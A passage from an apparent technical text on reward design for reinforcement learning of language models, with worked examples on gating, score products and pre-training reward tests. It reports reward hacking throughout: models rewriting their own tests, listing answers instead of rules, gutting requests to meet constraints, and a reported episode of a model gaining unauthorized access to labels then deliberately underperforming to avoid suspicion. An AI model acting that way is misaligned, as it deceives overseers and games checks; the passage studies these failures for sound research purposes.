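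A gated weight has a different meaning from an ungated one. Without a gate, as described earlier, shortening pays whenever the drop in accuracy is smaller than the length weight w. With a gate, it pays only if

p_short · (1 + w) > p_long

Here p_short and p_long are again the success rates of short and long answers. With w = 0.25, shortening lowers the expected reward if short answers keep less than 80% of the accuracy of long ones. For a problem that long answers solve 20% of the time, that threshold is a 16% success rate. Without the gate, the same weight would favor shortening on this problem even if short answers never solved it. With the gate and w = 1, short answers need to keep only half the accuracy.

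This may explain why the weights became easier to use. When Liu and colleagues lowered the gated weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose steadily on both AIME and MATH. Changing the ungated weight had produced small, inconsistent effects.

The same principle applies to a price per token. In the earlier example, accuracy after L tokens was 0.9(1 − e^(−L/T)), and a charge of c = 0.000075 per token on every answer made the policy give up on the hardest problem. If only correct answers pay the charge, the expected reward becomes

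0.9(1 − e^(−L/T)) · (1 − cL)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best length satisfies e^(L/T) + L/T = 1 + 1/(cT).

| Difficulty T | Best length, every answer pays | Accuracy | Best length, only correct answers pay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,485 | 82.5% | 2,473 | 82.4% |
| 4,000 | 4,394 | 60% | 4,624 | 62% |
| 8,000 | 3,244 | 30% | 5,474 | 45% |
| 12,000 | 0 | 0% | 5,829 | 35% |

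The gate barely affects the easy problem, but it raises the best length on the hardest one from zero to about 5,800 tokens. The best length never falls to zero because giving up gets no reward. As problems get harder, it approaches 6,667 tokens, which is half the length at which the penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer. Beyond that length of 13,333 tokens, a correct answer would score below a wrong one, so the designer should cap the penalty below 1.

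### Multiplying two scores

Multiplying two scores is useful when neither is reliable by itself. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply a verifier's score by that of a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability that a human wrote the output. They train the discriminator alongside the policy, using examples of good work, so it keeps adapting to what the policy produces.

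They compared this product with a sum on two tasks. The first was fixing bugs in Python programs, where models trained with ordinary RLVR tend to rewrite the whole program, while human programmers change only a few tokens. The product and the sum gave similar results. Under both, small, human-looking edits raised the discriminator's score and did not conflict with passing the tests.

The second task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can earn the verifier's reward by rewriting the test. The examples of good work came from another language model, and 10% of them cheated in this way. The product did much better than the sum, raising true accuracy from 20% to 60% and keeping cheating to about 1%. Training on the verifier alone led to cheating rates above 96%, even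 with a KL penalty.

Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and scores 0.5 with the discriminator, while rewriting the test always succeeds but scores only 0.05.

| Strategy | Average reward, sum | Average reward, product |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Rewriting the test | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

Cheating earns more than honest work under the sum and less under the product, but the result for the product depends on the discriminator detecting the cheating. If it scored both strategies 0.5, cheating would earn 0.50 under the product and honest work only 0.10. Consistent with this, cheating rose briefly around step 30 of the real run, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had by then learned to detect it.

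Multiplying correctness by a style score puts correctness first when comparing a wrong output with a correct one, without needing a weight, but it doesn't do so for the policy as a whole. The average reward is the pass rate times the average style score of the outputs that pass. A policy that passes 65% of the time with an average style score of 0.5 therefore averages 0.325, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average style score of 0.7 averages 0.35. A designer who wants to limit this trade-off can use correctness × (1 + w · style) instead. With w = 0.1, even the largest possible improvement in style can't make up for losing more than about 9% of the correct answers.

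The second factor also has to stay positive. Damani and colleagues considered log(D/(1 − D)), where D is the discriminator's probability, but they use D itself. When D is 0.2, the log expression is −1.39, so a correct output would score below a wrong one, which gets 0.

### What ToolRLA's formula does

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to call financial software for investment advisers. The reward is

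R = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

The format score is 0 or 1, and the correctness and efficiency scores are meant to lie between 0 and 1. The compliance score is −10 if the output breaks a financial regulation and 0 otherwise. Correctness is itself a product of three scores, which measure whether every tool name is real, what share of the required tools the model called, and how accurate the parameters were.

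The text describes format as a gate that makes badly formed output "ineligible for positive reinforcement", but the formula is a plain sum with no gate. An output that makes the right calls efficiently but leaves out the required reasoning scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the same as a well-formed output that efficiently calls a tool that doesn't exist. Multiplying the other positive terms by the format score would create the gate, and the training code may do this even though the formula doesn't.

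The efficiency term has a similar problem. It equals 1 − (steps taken − best number of steps)/(best number of steps), with a minimum of 0 but no maximum. Suppose a task needs four accurate calls and the model stops after making one of them. Correctness is 0.25, but efficiency is 1 − (1 − 4)/4 = 1.75, so with a valid format the total is 3, the same as for completing all four calls. The stated range suggests that efficiency should be capped at 1, which would lower the unfinished attempt's total to 2.25.

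Multiplying the three scores inside the correctness term seemed to help. Before a final stage of training on human preferences, the model trained this way made tool errors on 15% of 500 test queries and completed 88% of tasks. The figures were 22% and 80% when the scores were added, and 21% and 82% with a simple pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit was therefore no better than pass or fail unless a made-up tool name could reduce it to zero. These results support multiplying parts of one correctness score, but they don't test the missing format gate. They also come from a private test set, with no repeated runs reported. One drawback of multiplying is that a model that calls a non-existent tool gets 0 for correctness, even if it reads the error message and then finishes the task correctly.

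### When a penalty outranks everything else

The compliance penalty takes priority over the other terms, as Liu describes. The other three terms add up to at most 3, so an output that breaks a regulation scores −7 or less, and any other output scores at least 0. Any penalty greater than 3 would give the same ranking. Liu reports that 5 was not enough and that 20 was no better than 10, but gives no figures to support this.

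Under GRPO, a larger penalty mostly weakens the effect of the other terms. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four score 3, three with wrong answers score 2, and the eighth would have scored 3 but breaks a regulation.

| Penalty | Advantage of correct rollouts | Advantage of wrong rollouts | Advantage of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 |
| 10 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 |
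| 20 | +0.44 | +0.29 | −2.64 |

The violation's advantage hardly changes, but the gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts shrinks from 0.63 to 0.15. If the last rollout had been an ordinary wrong answer, the gap would have been 2. The smaller gap does little harm when violations are rare, but early in training it could slow learning of the task itself.

A large penalty also can't make up for a weak detector. In *ToolRLA*, the model trained with a reward that added correctness scores and included the penalty broke regulations on 6.2% of test queries, compared with 6.5% for the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward. The checker caught obvious violations, such as promising a return, but missed subtler ones, such as saying that a client who had withdrawn money might be losing confidence in the market. Most of the reduction in violations to 0.8% came from the final stage of training,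 which used compliance officers' preferences between pairs of answers.

### Verma's smooth gate

A hard gate needs a clear line between right and wrong. Verma's search agent instead gets a word-overlap score, F1, between 0 and 1. After an ungated sum had ended in collapse, Verma changed the reward to

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · extras

The extras are the agent's score for using evidence, minus its penalties for cost, redundancy and invalid actions. They are multiplied by the gate F1 · σ(F1), which is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.05 when F1 is 0.1, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1. Since σ(F1) ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, the gate is roughly proportional to F1, and multiplying the extras by F1 alone would probably work about as well.

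Policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward, which is why a verifier can be any program. Verma's argument for a smooth gate over a hard one, that it keeps the reward differentiable, is therefore mistaken.

The advantage of a smooth gate is that it can rank partly correct rollouts. If two rollouts both have an F1 of 0.5, but the extras add up to 0.4 for one and −0.2 for the other, the smooth gate gives them rewards of 0.62 and 0.44. A hard gate that opens only at an F1 of 1 would give both of them 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 would separate them but create a jump. With extras of 0.4, increasing F1 from 0.49 to 0.51 would raise the reward from 0.49 to 0.91, even though the difference in F1 could come from a single word.

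If the extras add up to less than −1.37, the smooth gate gives a perfect answer a lower score than a completely wrong one, which gets 0. A designer can prevent this by limiting the total penalty to less than 1.

Verma tested the design by changing one part at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, no extras | Too many searches, then collapse; stopped around step 600 |
| No gate | Training survived, but performance was worse and declined |
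| Gate with a constant value | The worst of these variants, according to Verma |
| Gate kept, Clip-Cov removed | Performance swung up and down, and questions needing several searches got worse |

(Clip-Cov limits updates on certain tokens to keep the policy from becoming too predictable too early.) These results only weakly support using a gate. Verma gives no scores for the comparisons, and two evaluations of the best agent, each using 500 questions per dataset, produced different scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. If the constant gate multiplies the extra terms by the same number regardless of F1, the reward is a weighted sum, and the difference from the ungated version may come from the choice of weights or from chance. None of the runs used a hard gate, so the preference for a smooth one is untested.

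### What gating costs

A gate gives the policy nothing to learn from until it produces correct answers. Verma warns that a gate recreates the cold start on tasks that are too hard, so the remedies described earlier are needed before the gate can help.

If only one rollout in a group is correct, GRPO gives it the same advantage with or without the gated reward, so the gated reward can affect the update only when at least two rollouts are correct. The table shows how often groups of eight have that many.

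| Success rate | At least one correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 6% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 96% |

At a success rate of 5%, a gated format term therefore has no effect in 94% of groups. Lin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by teaching the format in two rounds of supervised training and removing questions that were too hard. The gate also doesn't limit a secondary term when every answer in a group is correct, so the difference between Lin and colleagues' rewards of 0.8 and 1 then determines the whole update.

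Gating also relies heavily on the correctness check, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts now earns the secondary rewards as well. In the earlier example, 9 of the 17 answers the program accepted were wrong, so more than half of the answers eligible for the secondary rewards would be wrong. A correct answer that the checker rejects loses those rewards too. *QuarkMedSearch* uses a language model as the checker, so anything that causes the model to accept a wrong answer also makes that answer eligible for the secondary rewards.

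A gate gives the policy no incentive to keep wrong answers short, readable or light on compute. When the policy is uncertain of its answer, it can keep reasoning up to the token limit without losing reward, which is consistent with the rise in long answers on AIME. A separate hard limit can contain compute use, but it also cuts off some correct answers.

### Choosing which terms to gate

Some secondary terms don't need a gate. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and gave the length point only if every test passed. They then added an ungated point for code that ran without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 19.6% to 12.8%, averaged over four test sets, while the share of tests passed fell from 63.4% to 62.0%. Under GRPO, errors fell from 21% to 14%, and the share of tests passed rose from 60.9% to 61.9%.

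The reward for code that runs without errors did little harm without a correctness gate, probably because a program has to run before it can pass a test. It can also help on hard problems, where getting code to run is a step towards a solution. It should stay small, though, because an empty program also runs without errors. A gate is most useful for terms like brevity, which a model can most easily satisfy by skipping the work.

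Rules that also apply to wrong answers should stay outside the gate. If an agent must never delete a user's files, the penalty for deleting them has to apply even when the agent fails its task. The same goes for a format that other software needs in order to read any answer, right or wrong.

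## Testing the reward on constructed answers before training

Calculating what an unfinished attempt would earn is enough to reveal that ToolRLA's efficiency score is uncapped. A designer can look for such faults systematically because the reward is an ordinary program that can score any text, including text no model wrote. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require a policy or a GPU.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this idea to published rewards for self-driving cars. It compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. Of the nine rewards described in enough detail to calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

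### Six answers and their order

For a prompt with a known solution, the designer writes six answers:

- the ideal answer, at a normal length
- an empty answer
- the shortest guess that could be right
- an answer that marks everything, such as a box around the whole image
- a right answer in the wrong format
- the ideal answer padded with useless text

The designer should write down the desired order before running the scoring program, since any order is easy to justify afterwards. The ideal answer belongs at the top and the padded one just below it. The malformed answer's place depends on the task. If other software can't read it, it may tie with the empty answer but shouldn't score lower. Some prompts should have "nothing" as their correct answer, because many scoring functions handle that case badly.

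*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, reports this kind of check for every task. Each scoring program graded the reference solution, which should score 1, and an empty folder and a folder of correctly named files with invalid contents, which should both score 0. The reference solutions all scored 1, but the empty folder scored between 0.05 and 0.25 on 22 tasks, and the invalid files scored in the same range on 23. Six tasks gave 0.10 for leaving the input files unchanged, which requires no work. Near misses are also worth testing, since answers with fixed numbers in place of formulas scored 0.75 to 0.79 on seven spreadsheet tasks.

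The malformed answer also tests the extractor. Verma's extractor returns an answer only if the output contains exactly one answer box, so useful test cases include an output with no box, one with two boxes and one whose box never closes. A looser extractor that falls back on the last number in the text almost always returns something, which looks like an improvement in the logs. In one of Verma's evaluations, a 512-token limit cut the model off before it reached its box, and the fallback extracted a number from the middle of the working. The model scored 90.5% after Verma fixed the evaluation, though it had looked broken before.

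### OCRia-1's three rules

Rangapur and colleagues tested every term of OCRia-1's reward on constructed answers before training. The failures they found led to three rules.

**A reward term must return zero when the output contains nothing for it to check.** A middle score such as 0.5 may seem neutral, but it gives credit for missing content. In OCRia-1's reward, a fixed middle score gave an empty answer a quarter of the summed score. This could happen if terms with half the total weight each returned 0.5.

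**A check on reading order must require content.** An empty page has no paragraphs out of order, so a check that only penalizes misordered paragraphs gives it full marks. Dividing the number of correctly ordered paragraphs by the number in the reference gives an empty page 0.

**A check on counts or labels must require correct placement.** Suppose a chart shows sales of 10 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, and the model swaps the two values. A check that only tests whether the numbers and years are present still gives full marks. OCRia-1's chart term gives credit for a value only if it is under the right row and column headers. The reward for finding forged text, described earlier, breaks this rule because it adds 0.5 for the right number of regions, wherever they are.

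Penalties can also make partial work score below no work, which is why OCRia-1 has no direct penalty for short outputs. Suppose such a penalty followed the first rule and returned zero for empty text. Half a page that earned 0.3 for its content and lost 0.4 for being short would score −0.1, while an empty output would score 0.

OCRia-1's length factor can't turn a positive score negative, and it penalizes short outputs only mildly. On a 4,000-character page, an output half as long as the reference keeps 93% of its content credit, and one a quarter as long keeps 50%.

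The penalty for unfinished tables checks for missing rows as well as unclosed table tags. With the tag check alone, a model would be penalized less for leaving a table out than for starting one and not finishing it.

### A worked example: finding faults in programs

Suppose a model reads a 100-line program, says whether it is faulty, and lists the faulty lines. Half the programs are faulty. The reward is

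R = verdict + 0.5 · IoU + 0.2 · format − 0.3 · (tokens / 4,000)

The verdict and format scores are 0 or 1, and IoU measures the overlap between the listed lines and the faulty ones. The designer also has to choose the IoU of an empty list on a clean program. A natural choice is to follow *GREx* (2026), a benchmark for outlining the objects that a phrase describes. When nothing in the image matches the phrase, it scores an empty prediction as 1 and any other prediction as 0.

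The table shows the scores of the six answers on a program with two faulty lines and on a clean program. The last two columns compare the *GREx* convention with counting an empty list as 0.

| Answer | Tokens | Faulty program | Clean program, empty list = 1 | Clean program, empty list = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2,000 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| Ideal, padded | 4,000 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
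| "Faulty", every line marked | 100 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| "No fault", no analysis | 100 | 0.19 | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal but malformed | 2,000 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The last two rows are in the wrong order. If the verifier can't read the malformed answer, the answer earns nothing for its verdict, lines or format and still pays for its length:

0 + 0 + 0 − 0.3 × (2,000 / 4,000) = −0.15

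The empty answer scores 0, so a policy that has not yet learned the format scores higher by writing nothing than by analysing the program. Applying the length penalty only when the verifier can parse the answer would give the two equal scores.

The zeros in the empty row also depend on how the code handles a missing list. If it treats a missing list as an empty one, and an empty list counts as 1, then a blank output earns 0.5 on every clean program, or 0.25 on average.

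### Lazy and honest strategies

On the clean program, the "no fault" guess scores higher than the ideal answer because it is equally right and much shorter. The guess does badly on faulty programs, so to find out whether this is a problem, the designer has to compare the average scores of strategies across clean and faulty programs, not the scores of single answers.

The lazy strategy always answers "no fault" in 100 tokens, which lowers its reward by 0.0075. The honest strategy analyses the program in 2,000 tokens, which lowers its reward by 0.15. It is right on 65% of faulty programs and 65% of clean ones, and when it correctly calls a program faulty, its list of lines has an average IoU of 0.4. Half the programs are faulty, so they contribute 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.13 to its average IoU. Clean programs contribute another 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 if a correct empty list counts as an IoU of 1.

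The gated version in the last row requires a valid format and adds the other terms only when the verdict is right. It also scores an empty list as 0. The last column gives the accuracy at which the honest strategy would earn the same reward as the lazy one.

| Reward | Always "no fault" | Honest analysis | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, empty list = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.0075 = **0.943** | 0.65 + 0.5 × (0.13 + 0.325) + 0.2 − 0.15 = **0.928** | 66% |
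| Sum, empty list = 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.0075 = **0.693** | 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.2 − 0.15 = **0.765** | 58% |
| Gated | 0.5 × (1 − 0.0075) = **0.496** | 0.65 × (1 − 0.15) + 0.5 × 0.13 = **0.618** | 52% |

The lazy strategy wins under the *GREx* convention because the reward counts the same decision twice. A correct "no fault" gets 1 for the verdict and 0.5 for the empty list, while a correct "faulty" gets only about 0.2 for its lines. The convention is reasonable in a benchmark like *GREx*, which separately reports accuracy on images without a target, but a reward combines its components into one total.

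The break-even accuracy matters because a policy usually starts out less accurate than it will become. At 55% accuracy, honest analysis is the higher-scoring strategy only under the gated reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* similarly calculated, for each of nine rewards, how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Under all nine, a car that crashed at the rate estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would still score at least as well as a parked one.

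The share of faulty programs also affects which strategy scores highest. If only 30% are faulty, always answering "no fault" is right 70% of the time, more often than the honest analysis, and this lazy strategy scores highest under all three rewards. Under the gated reward, the honest analysis scores highest only if at least 39% of the programs are faulty. Training on equal numbers of faulty and fault-free programs is a simple remedy. Giving more weight to verdicts on the rarer kind works less well under GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation removes much of the extra weight.

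Another lazy strategy is to always answer "faulty" and list all 100 lines. With IoU, it averages about 0.70, regardless of the value given to an empty list. If the reward used recall instead, with 0 for clean programs, this strategy would average 0.943. The honest strategy would average only 0.863, even if it found every faulty line whenever its verdict was right.

Close results need a further check because GRPO can reverse them. In the first row of the table, the lazy strategy leads by 0.67 on clean programs and trails by 0.64 on faulty ones. In a large group split equally between the two strategies, GRPO's normalisation changes these gaps to 1.10 and 1.24, so the update slightly favours honest analysis. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the update would favour the lazy strategy. A lead of 0.015 in either direction is too small to rely on.

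### Lazy strategies in existing rewards

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments and had to fix 16 in which a constant or trivial answer earned much of the score. In one, the agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every test program earned 75% of the best honest attempt's score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. In another, the agents wrote a graphics driver, and failure was the correct result in 93% of the visible compilation tests. The three best-scoring drivers reached 0.71 to 0.76, mostly by always reporting failure, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

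One chemistry task was to name the ingredients of a given molecule, and the reward scored answers by their similarity to the true ingredients. Simply repeating the given molecule scored 0.67, more than the average for genuine but wrong attempts.

Testing only constant answers can miss the reward available from random guessing. In one cryptography environment, programs had to accept valid test cases and reject invalid ones, and their score was the product of their success rates on the two kinds. A program that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. In a simulation, the coin-flipping program scored about eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation.

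Zarov and colleagues used several fixes. One was Youden's J, the sum of the two success rates minus 1, which gives both the constant answer and the coin flip an average score of 0. They also added automatic tests to confirm that a program scores about zero if it always passes, always fails, returns nothing or returns a constant.

Doing nothing can also be the right answer to some prompts. In τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer requests, some customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

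*From SFT to RL* (2026) describes a training run close to the program-fault example, using pairs of vulnerable code and its patched version. One reward gave +1 for the right type of vulnerability and −1 otherwise, and the model learned to call nearly everything safe. If a correct "safe" also earns +1, calling everything safe earns an average reward of 0 on such pairs. A model that actually analyzes the code earns an average reward equal to its success rate on vulnerable code plus its success rate on patched code, minus 1.

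A version of the model with only supervised training was right on about 17% of vulnerable code and 95% of patched code when judged on whether it explained the real cause. Honest analysis would therefore earn an average reward of just 0.12. A reward for explaining the cause left the same lazy strategy available, but training with that reward still improved the model. A narrow margin over a lazy strategy therefore suggests that training may fail, but doesn't prove that it will.

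### Exploits missing from the list

These tests cover only the answers that someone thought to write. For example, none of the six answers above contradicts itself, so they miss a loophole in the sum that counts an empty list as 0. A model can output "no fault" and still list suspect lines. On a clean program, the list's only drawback is a few extra tokens. On a faulty one, the list earns location credit despite the wrong verdict, worth 0.2 at an IoU of 0.4. The gated reward closes this loophole.

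Scoring answers one at a time also misses problems that arise when training compares them. Rangapur and colleagues tested every term before training, but the policy stripped all formatting in the run that normalised each term separately. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training too, but found many kinds of problem only when they read the rollouts.

Software can add to the list of constructed answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this for rubrics, which are sets of criteria for judging an answer. It constructs responses that satisfy the rubric but fail the task, confirms that they are defective, and revises the rubric until they score lower. It then attacks the revised rubric in the same way. This can uncover exploits that the designer missed, but it tries far fewer responses than a training run, which can produce millions of rollouts.

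## How models exploit a composite reward during training

Training can produce exploits that no list of test answers contains. Either a term accepts wrong answers and the policy learns to produce them, or every term measures what it should but the policy learns to satisfy the easy terms and neglects the hard one. In this invented example, a correct answer earns 1 and the other terms total at most 0.4.

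| Average score | At the start | Easy terms collected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, as the verifier scores it | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| True correctness | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Other terms | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Total reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The total reward rises whether the policy collects easy terms or produces wrong answers that the checker accepts. Logging each term separately reveals the first problem, because the correctness score falls. Accepted errors raise that score, so they look like progress in the log. A gate or smaller weights on the easy terms can stop the policy from increasing them at the expense of correctness, but accepted errors require a better checker or another source of information about which answers are right.

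### An agent that collected the easy terms

Before adopting the gate described earlier, Verma trained the 4-billion-parameter search agent on a plain sum of the same five terms: word overlap, grounding, and penalties for searches, repetition and malformed tool calls. Grounding measures whether the words of an answer appear in the passages the agent retrieved. The table shows how the run went. Exact match is the share of held-out questions on which the answer equals the reference.

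| Step | Training score | Exact match | Grounding | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Improving | Under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% | About 1 |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Misleading | Not given |
| 1,416, with twice the length limit | Collapsed again | Bad | Not given | Not given |

The table suggests that the agent learned to search very little, which is a simpler explanation than Verma's view that it learned to look busy by searching a lot and citing what it found. By step 1,000 the agent was making about one search, which incurs little penalty, cannot repeat an earlier search and leaves few chances for a malformed call. If the agent then copies its answer from whatever that search returned, it also gets nearly full marks for grounding.

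The weights aren't published, but plausible values show how an agent can earn a higher reward by searching less. Suppose grounding has a weight of 0.3, repetition has a penalty weight of 0.1, and each search subtracts 0.05. On questions that need several facts, an agent that searches three times might average 0.40 for word overlap, 0.60 for grounding and 0.2 for repetition. Its reward is 0.40 + 0.18 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.41. An agent that searches once might average 0.30 for word overlap and 0.88 for grounding, with no repetition. Its reward is 0.30 + 0.26 − 0.05 = 0.51.

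At step 1,302 the outputs reached the length limit, so Verma doubled it. The second collapse convinced Verma that the structure of the reward was at fault, but the evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the comparisons described earlier, an ungated version did not collapse and word overlap alone did, so adding ungated terms is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse. The earlier stretch of training, when the score rose and accuracy fell, is better evidence of exploitation.

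Even that evidence is thin. It comes from one author's run of one small model. According to the book's text, reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the table shows the training score also collapsing at that step. Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If the two exact-match figures come from six datasets of that size, the drop of 6.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors. The later evaluations of the best agent are also inconsistent with one another. But the same pattern appeared in Lin and colleagues' medical search agent, whose format score rose while its correctness stayed flat.

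### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Logic puzzles provide the clearest case of a policy learning to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east. A simple verifier applies the rule to the given trains and checks the directions. The answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes this check without containing any rule.

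To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest puzzles. Its last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the simple verifier would have given.

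| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Score with the simple verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The simple verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano, which found almost no rules, above GPT-5. Some shortcuts were also hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, but its condition listed particular cars by name.

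Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the others produced any. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models that did go through RLVR produced no shortcuts either. (One of them, OLMo-3 32B, is the predecessor of the OLMo-3.1 model in the table, which had more RLVR and produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.)

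Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the renaming check. With the simple verifier as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250, after which the simple verifier's score kept rising and the renaming check's score levelled off, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the verifier.

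### Meeting the constraint and dropping the request

A verifier can also accept an answer because nobody wrote a check for the main task. Many developers train models to follow instructions by adding constraints that a program can check, such as "include exactly five numbers", to ordinary requests. The program checks only the constraint. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier gave this reply full marks, but a panel of language-model judges gave it 2 out of 10. The panel had given the same model 9.33 when the request came without the constraint.

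Yoon and colleagues then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with the usual reward, the share of constraints met. Across five set-ups, the share of test prompts whose constraints the model satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 2.05 points where a model had failed the constraint before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points even where it had passed both times.

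To remedy this, Yoon and colleagues add a likelihood term to the reward. It uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the model from before training assigns to an answer, given only the request without the constraints. A bare "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is an improbable answer to a request for an explanation, so its ℓ is low. When the reward simply increased with ℓ, the policy exploited that as well by writing long, repetitive text, which is predictable. The table gives the results for the smallest model.

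| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With a bonus that grows with ℓ | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| With a target range for ℓ | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The last row shows their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The ℓ values of these two answers normally form the bottom and the top of the target range. An answer below the range gets only its constraint score. An answer inside the range gets 0.1 more if it meets at least one constraint, and an answer above the range gets 0. For example, if the range is −1.5 to −0.6, an answer that meets every constraint earns 1 at ℓ = −5, 1.1 at −0.9 and 0 at −0.3.

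The size of the bonus hardly matters. CALIF kept quality at its original level with bonuses from 0.001 to 1, probably because GRPO enlarges even a tiny difference when all the answers in a group meet the constraints equally well. With a KL penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the model satisfied only 23.0% of the constraints, barely more than before training.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable because a strict constraint can make a full answer harder to write. The quality judge also rewards depth, which may lower the scores of short answers. However, on three other benchmarks that score answers against detailed criteria, training on constraints alone beat the starting models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF beat them in 40. Yoon and colleagues found the same decline in public models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints they compared, the version after RLVR satisfied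 more constraints and gave worse answers, though its training also included other tasks.

### Code, and what the system cards report

Evidence from programming is mixed. In Damani and colleagues' puzzle, described earlier, nearly every rollout ended up rewriting its own test. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ordinary weak tests barely affected held-out accuracy. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks with either about 3 or about 105 tests per task, using five random seeds for each setting. After 400 steps, the fuller tests had an advantage of only 0.2 points, and the preregistered analysis put it below 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

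The weak tests rewarded bad code. Of 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the fuller tests, 48% contained real bugs, and the rest reflected faults or oddities in the tests. But such programs were as common in the first steps of training as they were in the long run, and the model had written the same wrong programs before training. Training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for loopholes.

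It probably matters that listing the directions works on every train puzzle, while a wrong program that passes a weak test on one of these programming tasks is useless for any other. Some success on the train puzzles comes from listing the directions, so each such success makes the model more likely to list them on the next puzzle. In the largest category of rewarded programming errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Larger models and longer runs may still behave differently.

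Some models reason about the grader in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two examples from Anthropic's model reports. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted their output to it. In the report on Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are individual episodes that Anthropic chose to report, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

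### When reward rises and correctness falls

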